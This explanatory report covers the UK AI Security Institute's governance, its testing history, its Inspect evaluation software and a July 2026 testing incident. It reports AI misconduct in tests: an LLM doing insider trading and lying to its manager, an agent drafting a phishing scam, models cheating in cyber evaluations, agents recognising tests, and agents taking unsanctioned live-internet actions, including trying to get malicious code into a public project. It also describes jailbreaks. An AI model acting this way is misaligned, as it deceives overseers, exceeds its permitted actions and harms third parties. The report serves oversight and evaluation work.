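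Google DeepMind was the one company that came out well in Politico's report, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving the institute access beforehand. TIME confirmed this in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. A company spokesperson said Google DeepMind did share the model with the institute, which is compatible with TIME's account if it did so after the release. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* that the campaign group PauseAI had published an open letter from 60 lawmakers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The letter accused the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges from a 2024 summit. The lawmakers' main complaint was that Google had released the model without key safety information it had promised to publish.

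### Later agreements, and what companies still withhold

The institute has since tried to make these relationships more formal. In November 2025 it started a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. One subject is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers check the reasoning a model writes out before its answer for signs of trouble. The government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Beaumont wrote that all of them include commitments to work with the institute. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models.

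A written memorandum of understanding is better than an assurance given at a conference, because officials can cite it when a company is slow to do what it agreed. But it is a statement of intent, and the government can't normally take a company to court for ignoring it.

In April 2026 the agreements seemed to be working well. Anthropic decided its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly, because it might find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to it for safety testing.

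The developers' consent isn't always enough to secure access. The Trump administration then blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining the newest American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 12 October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute had resumed testing. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributes this to work with both the developers and the US government. A British law compelling companies to share their models would have been awkward to enforce during the block, since an American developer would have had to defy one government or the other.

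Companies also withhold a good deal of information from the testers they admit. The institute says it has "privileged access" to their approaches to development, while The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers don't get information about how companies train their top models. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but withhold their data and training recipes. A model that does badly on a biology test may lack the knowledge, or its developer may have trained it not to reveal what it has learned, and an attacker might be able to undo that training. A tester who knew how the company had trained the model could judge much better which explanation was right.

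Even generous early access has limits. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at the institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some risks appear only once companies and public bodies are using a system.

### The case for a unit without powers

The institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, and it can't delay a release. The best argument for the founders' decision to build a research unit inside a ministry is speed. A ministry can start a team without an act of Parliament, and if the founders had waited for one, the institute might still not exist. The Taskforce was giving demonstrations to world leaders within about six months of its funding announcement.

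Narayan made a related argument about capacity in his October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in Industrial Revolution mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, so in 1833 it set up a factory inspectorate that began with four people. The comparison supports hiring experts before writing rules. But the institute currently has no equivalent of the 1833 inspectors' legal right to enter the mills.

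Cooperation is the other main benefit. Developers risk little by showing unreleased models to an institute that can't fine them, and in return skilled attackers look for weaknesses in those models free of charge. According to a ministerial answer of March 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute has found a large number of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. This is the strongest evidence for the voluntary approach, though it comes from the government that chose it. The industry also seems content. techUK, the technology trade association, welcomed the extra £120 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026) and noted that it had asked for more funding for the institute.

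Being inside government also gives the institute direct access to ministers. Leung worked as Starmer's adviser, for example, and Burnham drew on conversations with the institute when he warned in November 2026 that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little human involvement. An arm's-length regulator would find it harder to get ministers' attention that quickly.

### The case against

The institute has reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because a company that disliked its findings could stop sharing models. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding to protect its access, and it does publish unwelcome results. But the dependence may grow as the government accepts more from the companies. According to techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the new National AI Biosecurity Initiative up to £200 million in credits and model access, compared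 with £165 million from the government. The initiative is separate from the institute, but the same government would have to confront these companies if one of their models were unsafe.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, called the institute's work "invaluable" but found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. The last gap is the most serious, because better access wouldn't close it. If the institute found, two days before a launch, that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, it could tell the company and brief ministers, who could phone the chief executive. The institute could do nothing more if the company went ahead anyway.

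The Ada Lovelace Institute made a broader criticism. It argued that governments, including Britain's, had chosen to set up safety institutes instead of passing binding rules, and that model evaluation had become the institutes' dominant approach. On this view, a good testing body could even do harm by letting ministers feel they had dealt with the problem. The AI Security Institute is not to blame for that, and its published results have given campaigners for regulation some of their best material.

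Ministers can also steer the research. In February 2025, Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they come from, and had set up a criminal misuse team there to work with the Home Office. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). It saw the partnership as a move towards using frontier AI in defence, where it thinks these models introduce their own security weaknesses.

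Setting a public body's priorities is part of an elected minister's job, and Kyle's instruction to test models from every country is sensible. But ministers also have other dealings with AI companies, and a later minister could just as easily tell the institute not to examine something.

### The promised law

The usual remedy is a statutory footing, meaning an act of Parliament that defines the institute's job and powers. The government was already planning one in November 2024. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reports that ministers told a Commons committee they agreed that AI needed its own legislation, would shortly consult on rules for the few organisations developing the most powerful systems, and would put the institute on a statutory footing. According to eWeek, Kyle told technology executives that the bill would turn the institute into an "arm's length government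 body", which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

Ministers soon became less keen on new regulation. eWeek described Starmer as apparently moving towards a more business-friendly approach, since strict rules could put off investors. In July 2025, an MP asked in a written question whether the government planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. This makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, which already has a regulator, but it doesn't help testers get access to general-purpose models before release.

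In summer 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, which revived the subject of legislation. The government's AI update of 7 September still listed no bill on frontier AI. The next day, the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) said the bill covers systems able to seriously damage national security by circumventing or disabling human authorities. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill but were "exploring" narrower measures. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

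Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the announcement in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* because it contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI security incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and updates the security rules for essential services such as energy. Lord Tarassenko had already proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

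Commentators disagree about how far the government's clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. Miller, whose company sells AI security software, thought it too weak. He wrote in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that reporting a near miss remains voluntary. When Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

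Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* is closer to Miller's reading, since it described the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents occur and stop them happening again. It also said secondary legislation would follow. Ministers write such legislation and Parliament scrutinises it lightly, so the powers could still grow. But even on Smith's reading, a developer comes within the bill's scope because an energy company or data centre uses its model. This would usually happen after the model's release, too late for pre-deployment testing.

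Smith also warned that regulation has drawbacks, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain its figure. But the higher EU figure suggests that stricter regulation could mean more delays, which matters to the UK because it buys its best models from abroad.

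The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants an AI safety and security bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee proposed a separate regulator that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release. The committee no longer looks to the institute to hold these powers. Instead, the institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept.

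This has a clear advantage over the 2024 plan, because the institute's researchers could go on working with companies as colleagues while a new regulator enforced the rules. But companies might share less voluntarily if the researchers' findings could reach the regulator, which would then have to use its powers of access from the start.

For now, ministers can only ask AI companies to cooperate. According to an account 10 Downing Street published on 1 December 2026, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's help in independently evaluating their models.

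## The first evaluations, June 2023 to May 2024

When Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, he had one AI researcher and less than five months until the Bletchley summit. That was too little time to recruit a full testing team, so the Taskforce paid outside specialists to start work while it hired. By 24 July, five weeks after his appointment, the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits was developing tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. Contracts Finder (2023), a government register of public contracts, lists the price as £164,700 for four weeks' work.

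### The partner network

The Taskforce announced six partners in September 2023, and IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported three more on 20 October. Two more brought the total to 11 just before the summit. By February 2024 there were 22 partners, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), which also set out the institute's testing plan and described the summit demonstrations. The table lists the first 11 partners and three of the later ones.

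| Organisation | Announced | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (later METR) | September 2023 | Tests of what AI agents can do without human help |
| Redwood Research | September 2023 | Research on supervising capable models |
| RAND | September 2023 | Biological and other risks just beyond the frontier |
| Trail of Bits | September 2023 | Tests of cyber-attack skills |
| Collective Intelligence Project | September 2023 | Two secondees to develop tests of social effects |
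| Center for AI Safety | September 2023 | Links with the wider research community |
| Advai | October 2023 | Research on weaknesses in AI systems |
| Faculty | October 2023 | Research on how much AI helps novice attackers |
| Gryphon Scientific | October 2023 | Expertise in biology |
| Apollo Research | October 2023 | Research on deception by AI systems |
| OpenMined | October 2023 | Software for managing access to models and data |
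| FutureHouse | February 2024 | Biology tests in which a model can use tools |
| Pattern Labs | February 2024 | Cyber tests and analysis of safeguards |
| Fuzzy Labs | February 2024 | Help with building the test suite |

Some of these specialists had learned to test models by working for AI companies. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had run the safety evaluation of the programming model Codex at OpenAI. ARC Evals had checked OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves to new computers and keep running there. In 2023 few people without ties to the industry had done this kind of work, so the neutral testers Hogarth wanted were hard to find.

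Faculty had worked with the British government for nearly a decade. Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry members for research* mentions Faculty's early warning system for COVID-19 and its tool for the Home Office that detected Islamic State propaganda. The Taskforce asked Faculty how much large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could improve the abilities of a novice with bad intentions.

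### Contractors, secondees and staff

Trail of Bits continued working under a two-week contract for £88,000, also listed on Contracts Finder, and then under a third contract for £406,100. Both sides signed DSIT's *Framework Award Form* for the third contract on a Thursday, and work began the following Monday. The contract ended on 30 October, two days before the summit.

DSIT could move this quickly because it didn't invite competing bids. It said on Find a Tender, another procurement register, that only Trail of Bits could supply the services "owing to technical reasons". Early in 2024 it gave the same reason for hiring Gryphon Scientific and FutureHouse. That is plausible in a field with so few firms, but other firms had no chance to offer a lower price.

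Faculty received £487,325 for two months' research, according to Contracts Finder, and Advai's contract was worth £122,870. Together with Trail of Bits's three contracts, these come to about £1.27 million, just over 1% of the Taskforce's initial £100 million. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* reported that findings from the October partnerships would also inform discussions with companies, civil society groups and other governments.

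The institute bought more work after the summit. In January 2024 it hired FutureHouse for £235,084 (Find a Tender, 2024) and Trail of Bits for £255,600 to evaluate safeguards. The largest contract was for £1,054,475 over three months. According to Contracts Finder (2024), it covered models that handle more than text, the handling of biological data, spear-phishing (scam messages written for one particular victim) and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

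The Taskforce's own researchers did work that needed little more than access to models and good questions. They analysed how LLMs from 2021 to 2023 did on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. They also reproduced a published study of stereotypes in AI-generated images and built a new test for bias in career advice. The two secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project may have contributed to the bias work.

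### The Bletchley demonstrations

On the first day of the summit, the team gave 10-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

Trail of Bits broke a cyber-attack into small tasks, such as finding a weakness in software or smuggling out data, and scored LLMs against experts on each. It concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of these tasks. In one test, an LLM invented a convincing social media persona, and a propagandist could have produced thousands like it with little effort.

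The misuse research also compared LLMs with web search. The two often gave people about the same information, although LLMs were sometimes faster. In a few cases an LLM had an advantage because it could coach the user and help fix mistakes. But LLMs were frequently wrong, so a novice who trusted one might do worse than with a search engine. Faculty broke one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and fairly unskilled people could use them.

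To assess societal harm, the researchers described invented teenagers to an LLM and asked it to recommend a career, changing details such as the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the LLM recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time. In the image study, newer models produced better pictures but kept the stereotypes. In some cases, a request for "a poor white person" still produced mostly images of people who did not look white.

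The session on loss of control drew on three experiments by partners. ARC Evals told an AI agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent planned the scam, researched the student accurately and drafted an email to him, but got stuck setting up an account to send it from.

Apollo Research put an LLM in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio. The researchers told it that insider trading was illegal, then warned it that the company might go bankrupt and sent it an illegal tip about a coming merger. The LLM traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied when its manager asked whether it had inside information.

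Redwood Research had a capable model write code with deliberate security flaws and asked a weaker model to find them. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time. This matters because people may one day have to rely on weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones.

AISI published no separate summary of the fourth session, on unpredictable progress. The microbiology results show why the subject worried the team. In 2021, nearly every model failed a test that the best models could mostly pass two years later.

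Faculty had to break the safeguards only once to show that they could fail. But Apollo's 70% is weak evidence of how often AI systems would break the law in real companies, because the researchers wrote the pressure and the temptation into the scenario. A scenario with less of either might have produced a much lower figure. The institute acknowledged this, writing that the purpose was "not to present robust evaluations research".

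The claim that LLMs help novice attackers rested on the judgement of Trail of Bits' experts. There was no comparison group of novices working without an LLM, so Trail of Bits couldn't measure how much difference the LLM made. The careers test was better designed because it changed one fact about a teenager at a time, so the change in advice almost certainly came from that fact. But the diplomat example is a single profile, and it may have been chosen for the 10-minute presentation to ministers because it was striking.

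### The February 2024 testing plan

In its testing plan of 9 February 2024, the institute kept three of the four summit themes and dropped unpredictable progress as a heading. It made safeguards, which had been part of the misuse demonstration, a separate area. It limited its misuse work to chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. Its work on societal impacts would cover how talking to AI systems affects people and what people use the systems for. For autonomous systems, it would examine whether an AI could copy itself online, deceive people or build a more capable AI.

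The plan's three main methods were automated question sets, red-teaming by human experts, and human uplift studies. The question sets would give a quick but shallow measure of what a model knew, and the experts would use the results to decide where to look during red-teaming. The uplift studies would then add a comparison group, missing from the summit's misuse research, that had only existing tools such as web search. The institute also planned separate tests for AI agents, which can make plans and use tools like a web browser.

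The institute chose areas where the risks looked serious and where it or a partner had the skills to test them. That was sensible for a team of two dozen researchers, but it meant that which risks the government measured depended partly on which specialists were available.

The institute couldn't test every new model either. It planned to pick those most likely to be dangerous, judging by the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be. It acknowledged that these are rough guides, because a company may find a way to train a capable model with less computing power.

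The institute kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests by training a model to do well on the questions. This was a reasonable precaution, but it also made the results harder for outsiders to check. When the institute published its first results in May 2024, it said it was setting up an external panel to review future publications, which would help a little.

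### The first published results, May 2024

On 20 May 2024 the institute published results for five publicly available LLMs, which it identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It had tested an unreleased model earlier, but these were the first detailed findings it made public. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) said the work focused on how people could use such models to undermine national security.

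| Area | Models | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 5 | Over 600 private questions | Most models did about as well as experts |
| Cyber, school level | 5 | 83 public challenges | The best models solved more than half |
| Cyber, university level | 5 | 12 public challenges | Some success with one type of problem |
| Short software tasks | 3 | Under an hour for an expert | Two models completed 20–40%, the third under 10% |
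| Long software tasks | 2 | Over four hours for an expert, up to 20 | Neither model completed any |
| Safeguards | 4 | Public and private sets of harmful questions | All were highly vulnerable to simple attacks |

The chemistry and biology questions ranged from textbook biology to material that required specialist papers or laboratory experience, and one group dealt with automating experiments. The human experts, who had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Green did slightly worse than the experts, and Yellow gave more incomplete answers. Purple beat the experts at suggesting new approaches in advanced biology. On questions about programming laboratory robots, models sometimes invented commands that didn't exist.

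Only two or three experts answered each question in three of the four subject groups. In the fourth, advanced biology, 11 experts each answered a portion of the questions. With so few people, one unusually good or bad expert could noticeably shift the comparison.

An AI system also did the grading. On a set of test replies, it accepted answers that human graders had rejected less than 1% of the time, but it was much less reliable on partly correct answers. AISI measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The AI grader scored 0.52 with humans, compared with 0.8 between humans. Yellow's poor result depended largely on incomplete and partly complete answers, so it is less certain than the finding that most models matched the experts. The institute said it had improved the grader since the tests.

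Even a perfect score would only have shown scientific knowledge. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which a written exam can't measure. The institute was already running human uplift studies to find out how much AI helped people with real tasks, and was developing tests of longer scientific projects.

The cyber tests used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by, for example, breaking weak encryption. Each model had three attempts at each challenge and passed if it succeeded once. At university level, models could sometimes work out what a compiled program did but made no progress on other kinds of problem. Cryptography was the hardest subject overall.

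Most of the challenges were public, so the models might have seen the solutions in training. The institute therefore added 10 private challenges it had commissioned from experts. The models did about as well on these, which suggests that memorised solutions didn't explain their results, though 10 is a small sample.

For the software tasks, the institute gave models tools to run code and edit files. To reduce the risk of underestimating the models' abilities, it tried this set-up on GAIA, a public test for AI assistants. The set-up scored 25%, and the best rival system scored 32%. On short tasks, the models often failed through small errors, such as incorrect code syntax. On long tasks, they started with good plans but didn't test their work enough, and sometimes treated unfinished steps as complete.

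The safeguards results were the most worrying. Without any attack, most models refused most harmful requests, although Green complied with up to 28% of the private set. The institute's researchers then used simple attacks, most of which could be automated. Given five attempts per question, every model answered almost every question at least once.

An attack could make a model comply with a harmful request but also make its answer too inaccurate to be useful. To check for this, the researchers used the same attacks with harmless questions on similar subjects. They found no substantial fall in accuracy, though they couldn't be certain that the harmful answers were correct.

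Models have improved a great deal since then. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a multi-step simulated cyber-attack from start to finish.

The May results covered a good part of the February plan, but mostly with its quickest methods. They included no human uplift results and nothing on societal impacts. The results were also less useful to the public because the models were anonymous. A hospital choosing a chatbot could learn that four leading models had weak safeguards, but not whether the one it was considering was among them. Each developer did get detailed findings about its own model, so the companies could fix the problems without the embarrassment of a public ranking. Anonymity was probably a reasonable concession, since the institute had no power to demand access.

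### Buying tests or building them

Speed was the best reason to use contractors. Trail of Bits started work four days after signing its third contract, while Irving arrived about four months after agreeing to join. The Taskforce also found it easier to get money than people. The third contract cost £406,100 for six weeks, which would have paid nearly three researchers for a year at the institute's later £145,000 ceiling, before pensions and payroll taxes. But in September 2023 the Taskforce couldn't have hired three researchers in time for the summit.

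The drawback of using contractors is that their staff take much of what they have learned with them. To repeat Trail of Bits's summit assessment on the next generation of models, the institute would need the firm's experts back, or others with similar judgement. But its own staff could put the 600 science questions to a new model and have the automated grader mark them. The institute had also written its own testing software, Inspect, so it didn't need a supplier's permission to rerun the tests.

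The contracts from early 2024 suggest that one purchase easily led to another. Gryphon Scientific's contract grew by 47%, to £392,487, and was extended by four weeks, according to Contracts Finder. Pattern Labs' contract grew by half, to £293,151. The extra work may have been excellent value, but changing supplier in the middle of a round of testing would have been awkward.

Sensitive material is another reason to employ testers directly. If a private set of questions about dangerous biology leaked, it could help an attacker, and it would no longer be a fair test for a model that had trained on it. Each outside firm that handles the questions increases the risk of a leak. The institute planned to assess the capabilities most important to national security with experts from elsewhere in government, who could work with secrets unavailable to most contractors.

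The institute kept buying tests after it had more staff, but it wrote more of the handover into its contracts. In September 2024 it hired Pattern Labs for two nine-month projects worth about £459,000 each. One contract, listed on Contracts Finder, required the firm to design evaluations, justify its choices and advise the institute on how to use them. Under the other, the firm's research team met one of the institute's researchers every week, which let the institute learn how the tests worked while it could still ask the people building them.

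## Evaluation software and secure test environments

Running a set of test questions on an AI model requires software to send each question, supply any tools, grade the answer and keep a record. The software has to work the same way for every company's model. The institute wrote its own program, called Inspect, and published the code in May 2024 for anyone to use.

### Why a government team wrote software and gave it away

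The institute compares models from rival companies. If it had borrowed one developer's testing tools, a competitor could have blamed a poor result on the tools. With its own program, the institute could also add features as soon as a new kind of model needed them. The UK government had said in the institute's founding document that its research would provide "technical tools for governance and regulation".

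The institute shared Inspect with other organisations. Those that test AI models often lack shared standards of measurement, as AISI noted in November 2024. Two teams can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores, perhaps because one team gave the model more time to reason. If both use the same code and settings, they can rule out that explanation. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, said in an AISI announcement that he wanted to give governments, researchers and AI companies a foundation for working together on tests.

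Inspect contains no dangerous information, so it was easier to publish than the institute's confidential test questions. Outsiders can check the software that runs and scores those tests, and they sometimes improve it without pay. The main drawback is that a bug in shared software can distort every user's results at once.

### The parts of Inspect

An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and running it produces a log.

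The dataset is a list of problems, usually with a correct answer or a marking guide for each. A researcher can load it into Inspect from an ordinary spreadsheet file and specify which columns hold the problems and answers.

The solver runs the model. In one example in AISI's documentation, it sends each question to the model and collects the response. Researchers can also chain solvers, and another AISI example includes a step in which the model criticises its own answer. For an AI agent, the solver also provides tools. The model might use one to run code, for instance, and receive the output before its next step. Researchers therefore do much of their elicitation work in the solver.

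AISI explains that researchers can also limit the messages, time or tokens (fragments of text) that a model may use on each problem. In summer 2026, AISI reported that raising the limits on computing changed both the measured ability of agents and how fast the best models appeared to be improving.

The scorer grades the output. A text comparison is enough for multiple-choice questions, but a person or a second AI model has to judge free-form answers.

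Inspect records each run in a log, which it saves by default in a folder on the researcher's computer. AISI's 2024 documentation, *Inspect AI*, describes a viewer for reading the log. If a model fails, a researcher can check the log to see whether the model misunderstood the problem, refused to answer or ran out of time.

### A worked example: 20 out of 50

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model, A, repairs faulty computer programs. The dataset has 50 broken programs. The solver gives the model each program, a description of the fault, and tools for editing and running code. The scorer runs a hidden set of checks on the repaired program and awards 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't. The log stores the model's messages, tool use and scores. Model A repairs 20 programs, a success rate of 40%.

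On a different set of 50 programs, the model might have repaired 17 or 24. The standard error measures how much the success rate would typically vary between such samples. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Here that is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 50, or about 7 percentage points. A common rule of thumb is to allow two standard errors either way, so model A's success rate on programs of this kind is probably between 26% and 54%.

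Now suppose model B repairs 25 of the programs, or 50%. Its standard error is also about 7 points. To find the standard error of the difference between two independent results, the researcher squares both standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 10 points. B's lead is also 10 points, and if the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about three times in ten. The researcher therefore can't yet say that B is better.

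Because both models attempted the same programs, the researcher can use the log to compare them more precisely. Suppose both models repaired 18 programs, A alone repaired two, B alone repaired seven, and neither repaired the other 23. Only the nine programs where their results differed help show which model is better. Pairing the results reduces the standard error of the difference to about 6 points, because an unusually easy or hard program affects both models. B's 10-point lead is still less than two standard errors. Without pairing, the researcher would need about 200 programs for a lead of that size to reach two standard errors.

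A standard error reflects only the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success proves a system can do at least that much, and that a score supports predictions about tasks drawn from the same set. It is much less clear how well the ability transfers to other settings. Model A's 40% on short programs would be a poor guide to its performance on a hospital's old records system.

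The standard error doesn't cover grading mistakes either. If the scorer wrongly passed three of A's 30 failures, the researcher would report 46% instead of 40%. Testing the model on 5,000 programs would shrink the standard error but wouldn't correct the scorer's mistakes.

### What the institute added

AISI has since released many companion tools. The table lists the main ones and gives approximate dates where necessary.

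| Date | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Inspect Evals | Ready-made tests |
| May 2025 | HiBayES | Statistical analysis of results |
| Mid-2025 | Framework for automated graders | Checking AI models that mark answers |
| August 2025 | Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit | Running AI agents in isolation |
| October 2025 | ControlArena | Experiments in AI control |
| Early 2026 | Guide to Inspect Scout | Analysing transcripts |
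| June 2026 | Engineering Playbook | Building a whole testing platform |
| August or September 2026 | optstop | Deciding when to stop repeating a test |
| October 2026 | Transect | Following an agent's work step by step |

Inspect Evals began with dozens of tests, including most of those that developers commonly report for their own models, and had more than 200 by June 2026. Researchers can use the collection instead of rewriting well-known tests.

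HiBayES uses hierarchical Bayesian modelling, a statistical method for results that fall into groups. Test results often do, because an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. If model A had five attempts at each of the 50 broken programs, there would be 250 results, and the simple formula would give a standard error of 3 points. But if A always repaired the same 20 programs and always failed on the rest, the repeats would add no information about how it would do on other programs, and the standard error would still be 7 points. A hierarchical model accounts for this by estimating the variation between tasks separately from the variation between attempts.

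A hierarchical model also helps with small groups. Suppose 10 of the 50 programs were in an obscure programming language and A repaired only one of them. The hierarchical model would raise the estimate for that language from 10% towards A's overall average, because 10 programs are weak evidence.

The work on automated graders addressed a weakness in the institute's May 2024 results, in which its AI grader had trouble with partly correct answers. The new framework lets researchers assess the grader's reliability and answer their main research question in the same analysis. For example, a researcher could compare two models and estimate how much more lenient the AI grader was than human experts. The optstop tool saves money by concentrating repeated attempts on the tasks where they are most useful. A task that a model has solved ten times out of ten usually needs fewer further attempts than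 one it has solved five times out of ten.

The transcript tools exist because a score can be misleading even when the grader works properly. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by a route the testers didn't intend gets the same mark as one that solves the problem, and people can tell the difference only by examining the transcript. An agent may work for hours, so people can't read every transcript in full, and the tools help them decide which parts to examine.

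Other tools manage the computers that the tests run on. An agent that can write and run code might delete files or attack other machines, so testers put it in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to anything outside it. AISI's Engineering Playbook describes sandboxing as one of five layers of a testing platform. The others are the evaluation software, a controlled connection to companies' models, the researchers' own workspace, and supercomputing for the largest open-weight models. AISI published the playbook because testing teams rarely document this infrastructure, so each new team has to build it from scratch.

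### Who else uses Inspect

Most of the evidence of outside use comes from AISI itself. It says that other governments, which it doesn't name, have adopted Inspect and the sandboxing tools. It also says that Apollo Research, which ran the insider-trading experiment shown at Bletchley, dropped its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect. According to AISI, more than 240 people have helped build Inspect, and the number who use it could be far larger.

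METR, the American non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, provides stronger evidence. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and said METR had built its own testing platform on top of it. His comments appeared in the institute's announcement, where criticism would have been out of place, but an organisation is unlikely to build its main platform on software it finds unreliable.

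There is less independent evidence of Inspect's use. In *AI Safety Institute's Inspect hello world example*, a walk-through written soon after the launch, a self-described newcomer to AI testing found the software easy to use and raised one question about its design. VIPS's *Inspect AI*, a college teaching page, calls the program a standard in AI safety and research circles. Both sources show that Inspect reached people beyond the institute's partners, but neither gives a number of users.

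Free contributions also create work, since somebody has to check them. The maintainers of *Inspect Evals* now accept code only from people they have approved. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the logs.

### Warnings before July 2026

By 2026 the institute was running very capable agents, sometimes with the developers' safeguards switched off, and its own experiments had shown that its test environments were imperfect. In April, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators. AISI warned that an agent might include sensitive information in its requests to outside services. It might also behave differently once it recognised a test, which would make the result less useful.

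In May, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published a report on the security of the access that companies give outside testers. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the report found no common framework for granting or revoking this access and no standard way to manage the passwords and keys.

On 7 July, the institute published the results of an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own platform that had the same defences as the original. The models found several incorrect settings. AISI acknowledged that a basic commercial alerting system missed all of the models' activity. A more advanced system caught some of it.

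### The July 2026 incident

Three weeks later, on the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. Agents in a cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute found no resulting real-world harm, though some of the actions had a limited effect outside the test.

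The evaluation used two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The institute ran seven models on them, 122 times in all, and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which the company's model, Mythos 5, took such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
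|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and some later agents used what it had left behind. The nine runs therefore weren't independent, and the simple formula for the standard error doesn't apply. The 21% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in such tests. AISI said that it couldn't yet estimate how likely the behaviour was in other conditions.

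None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. The institute had given them internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that stop a model from helping with attacks. The public can't use the models without these filters.

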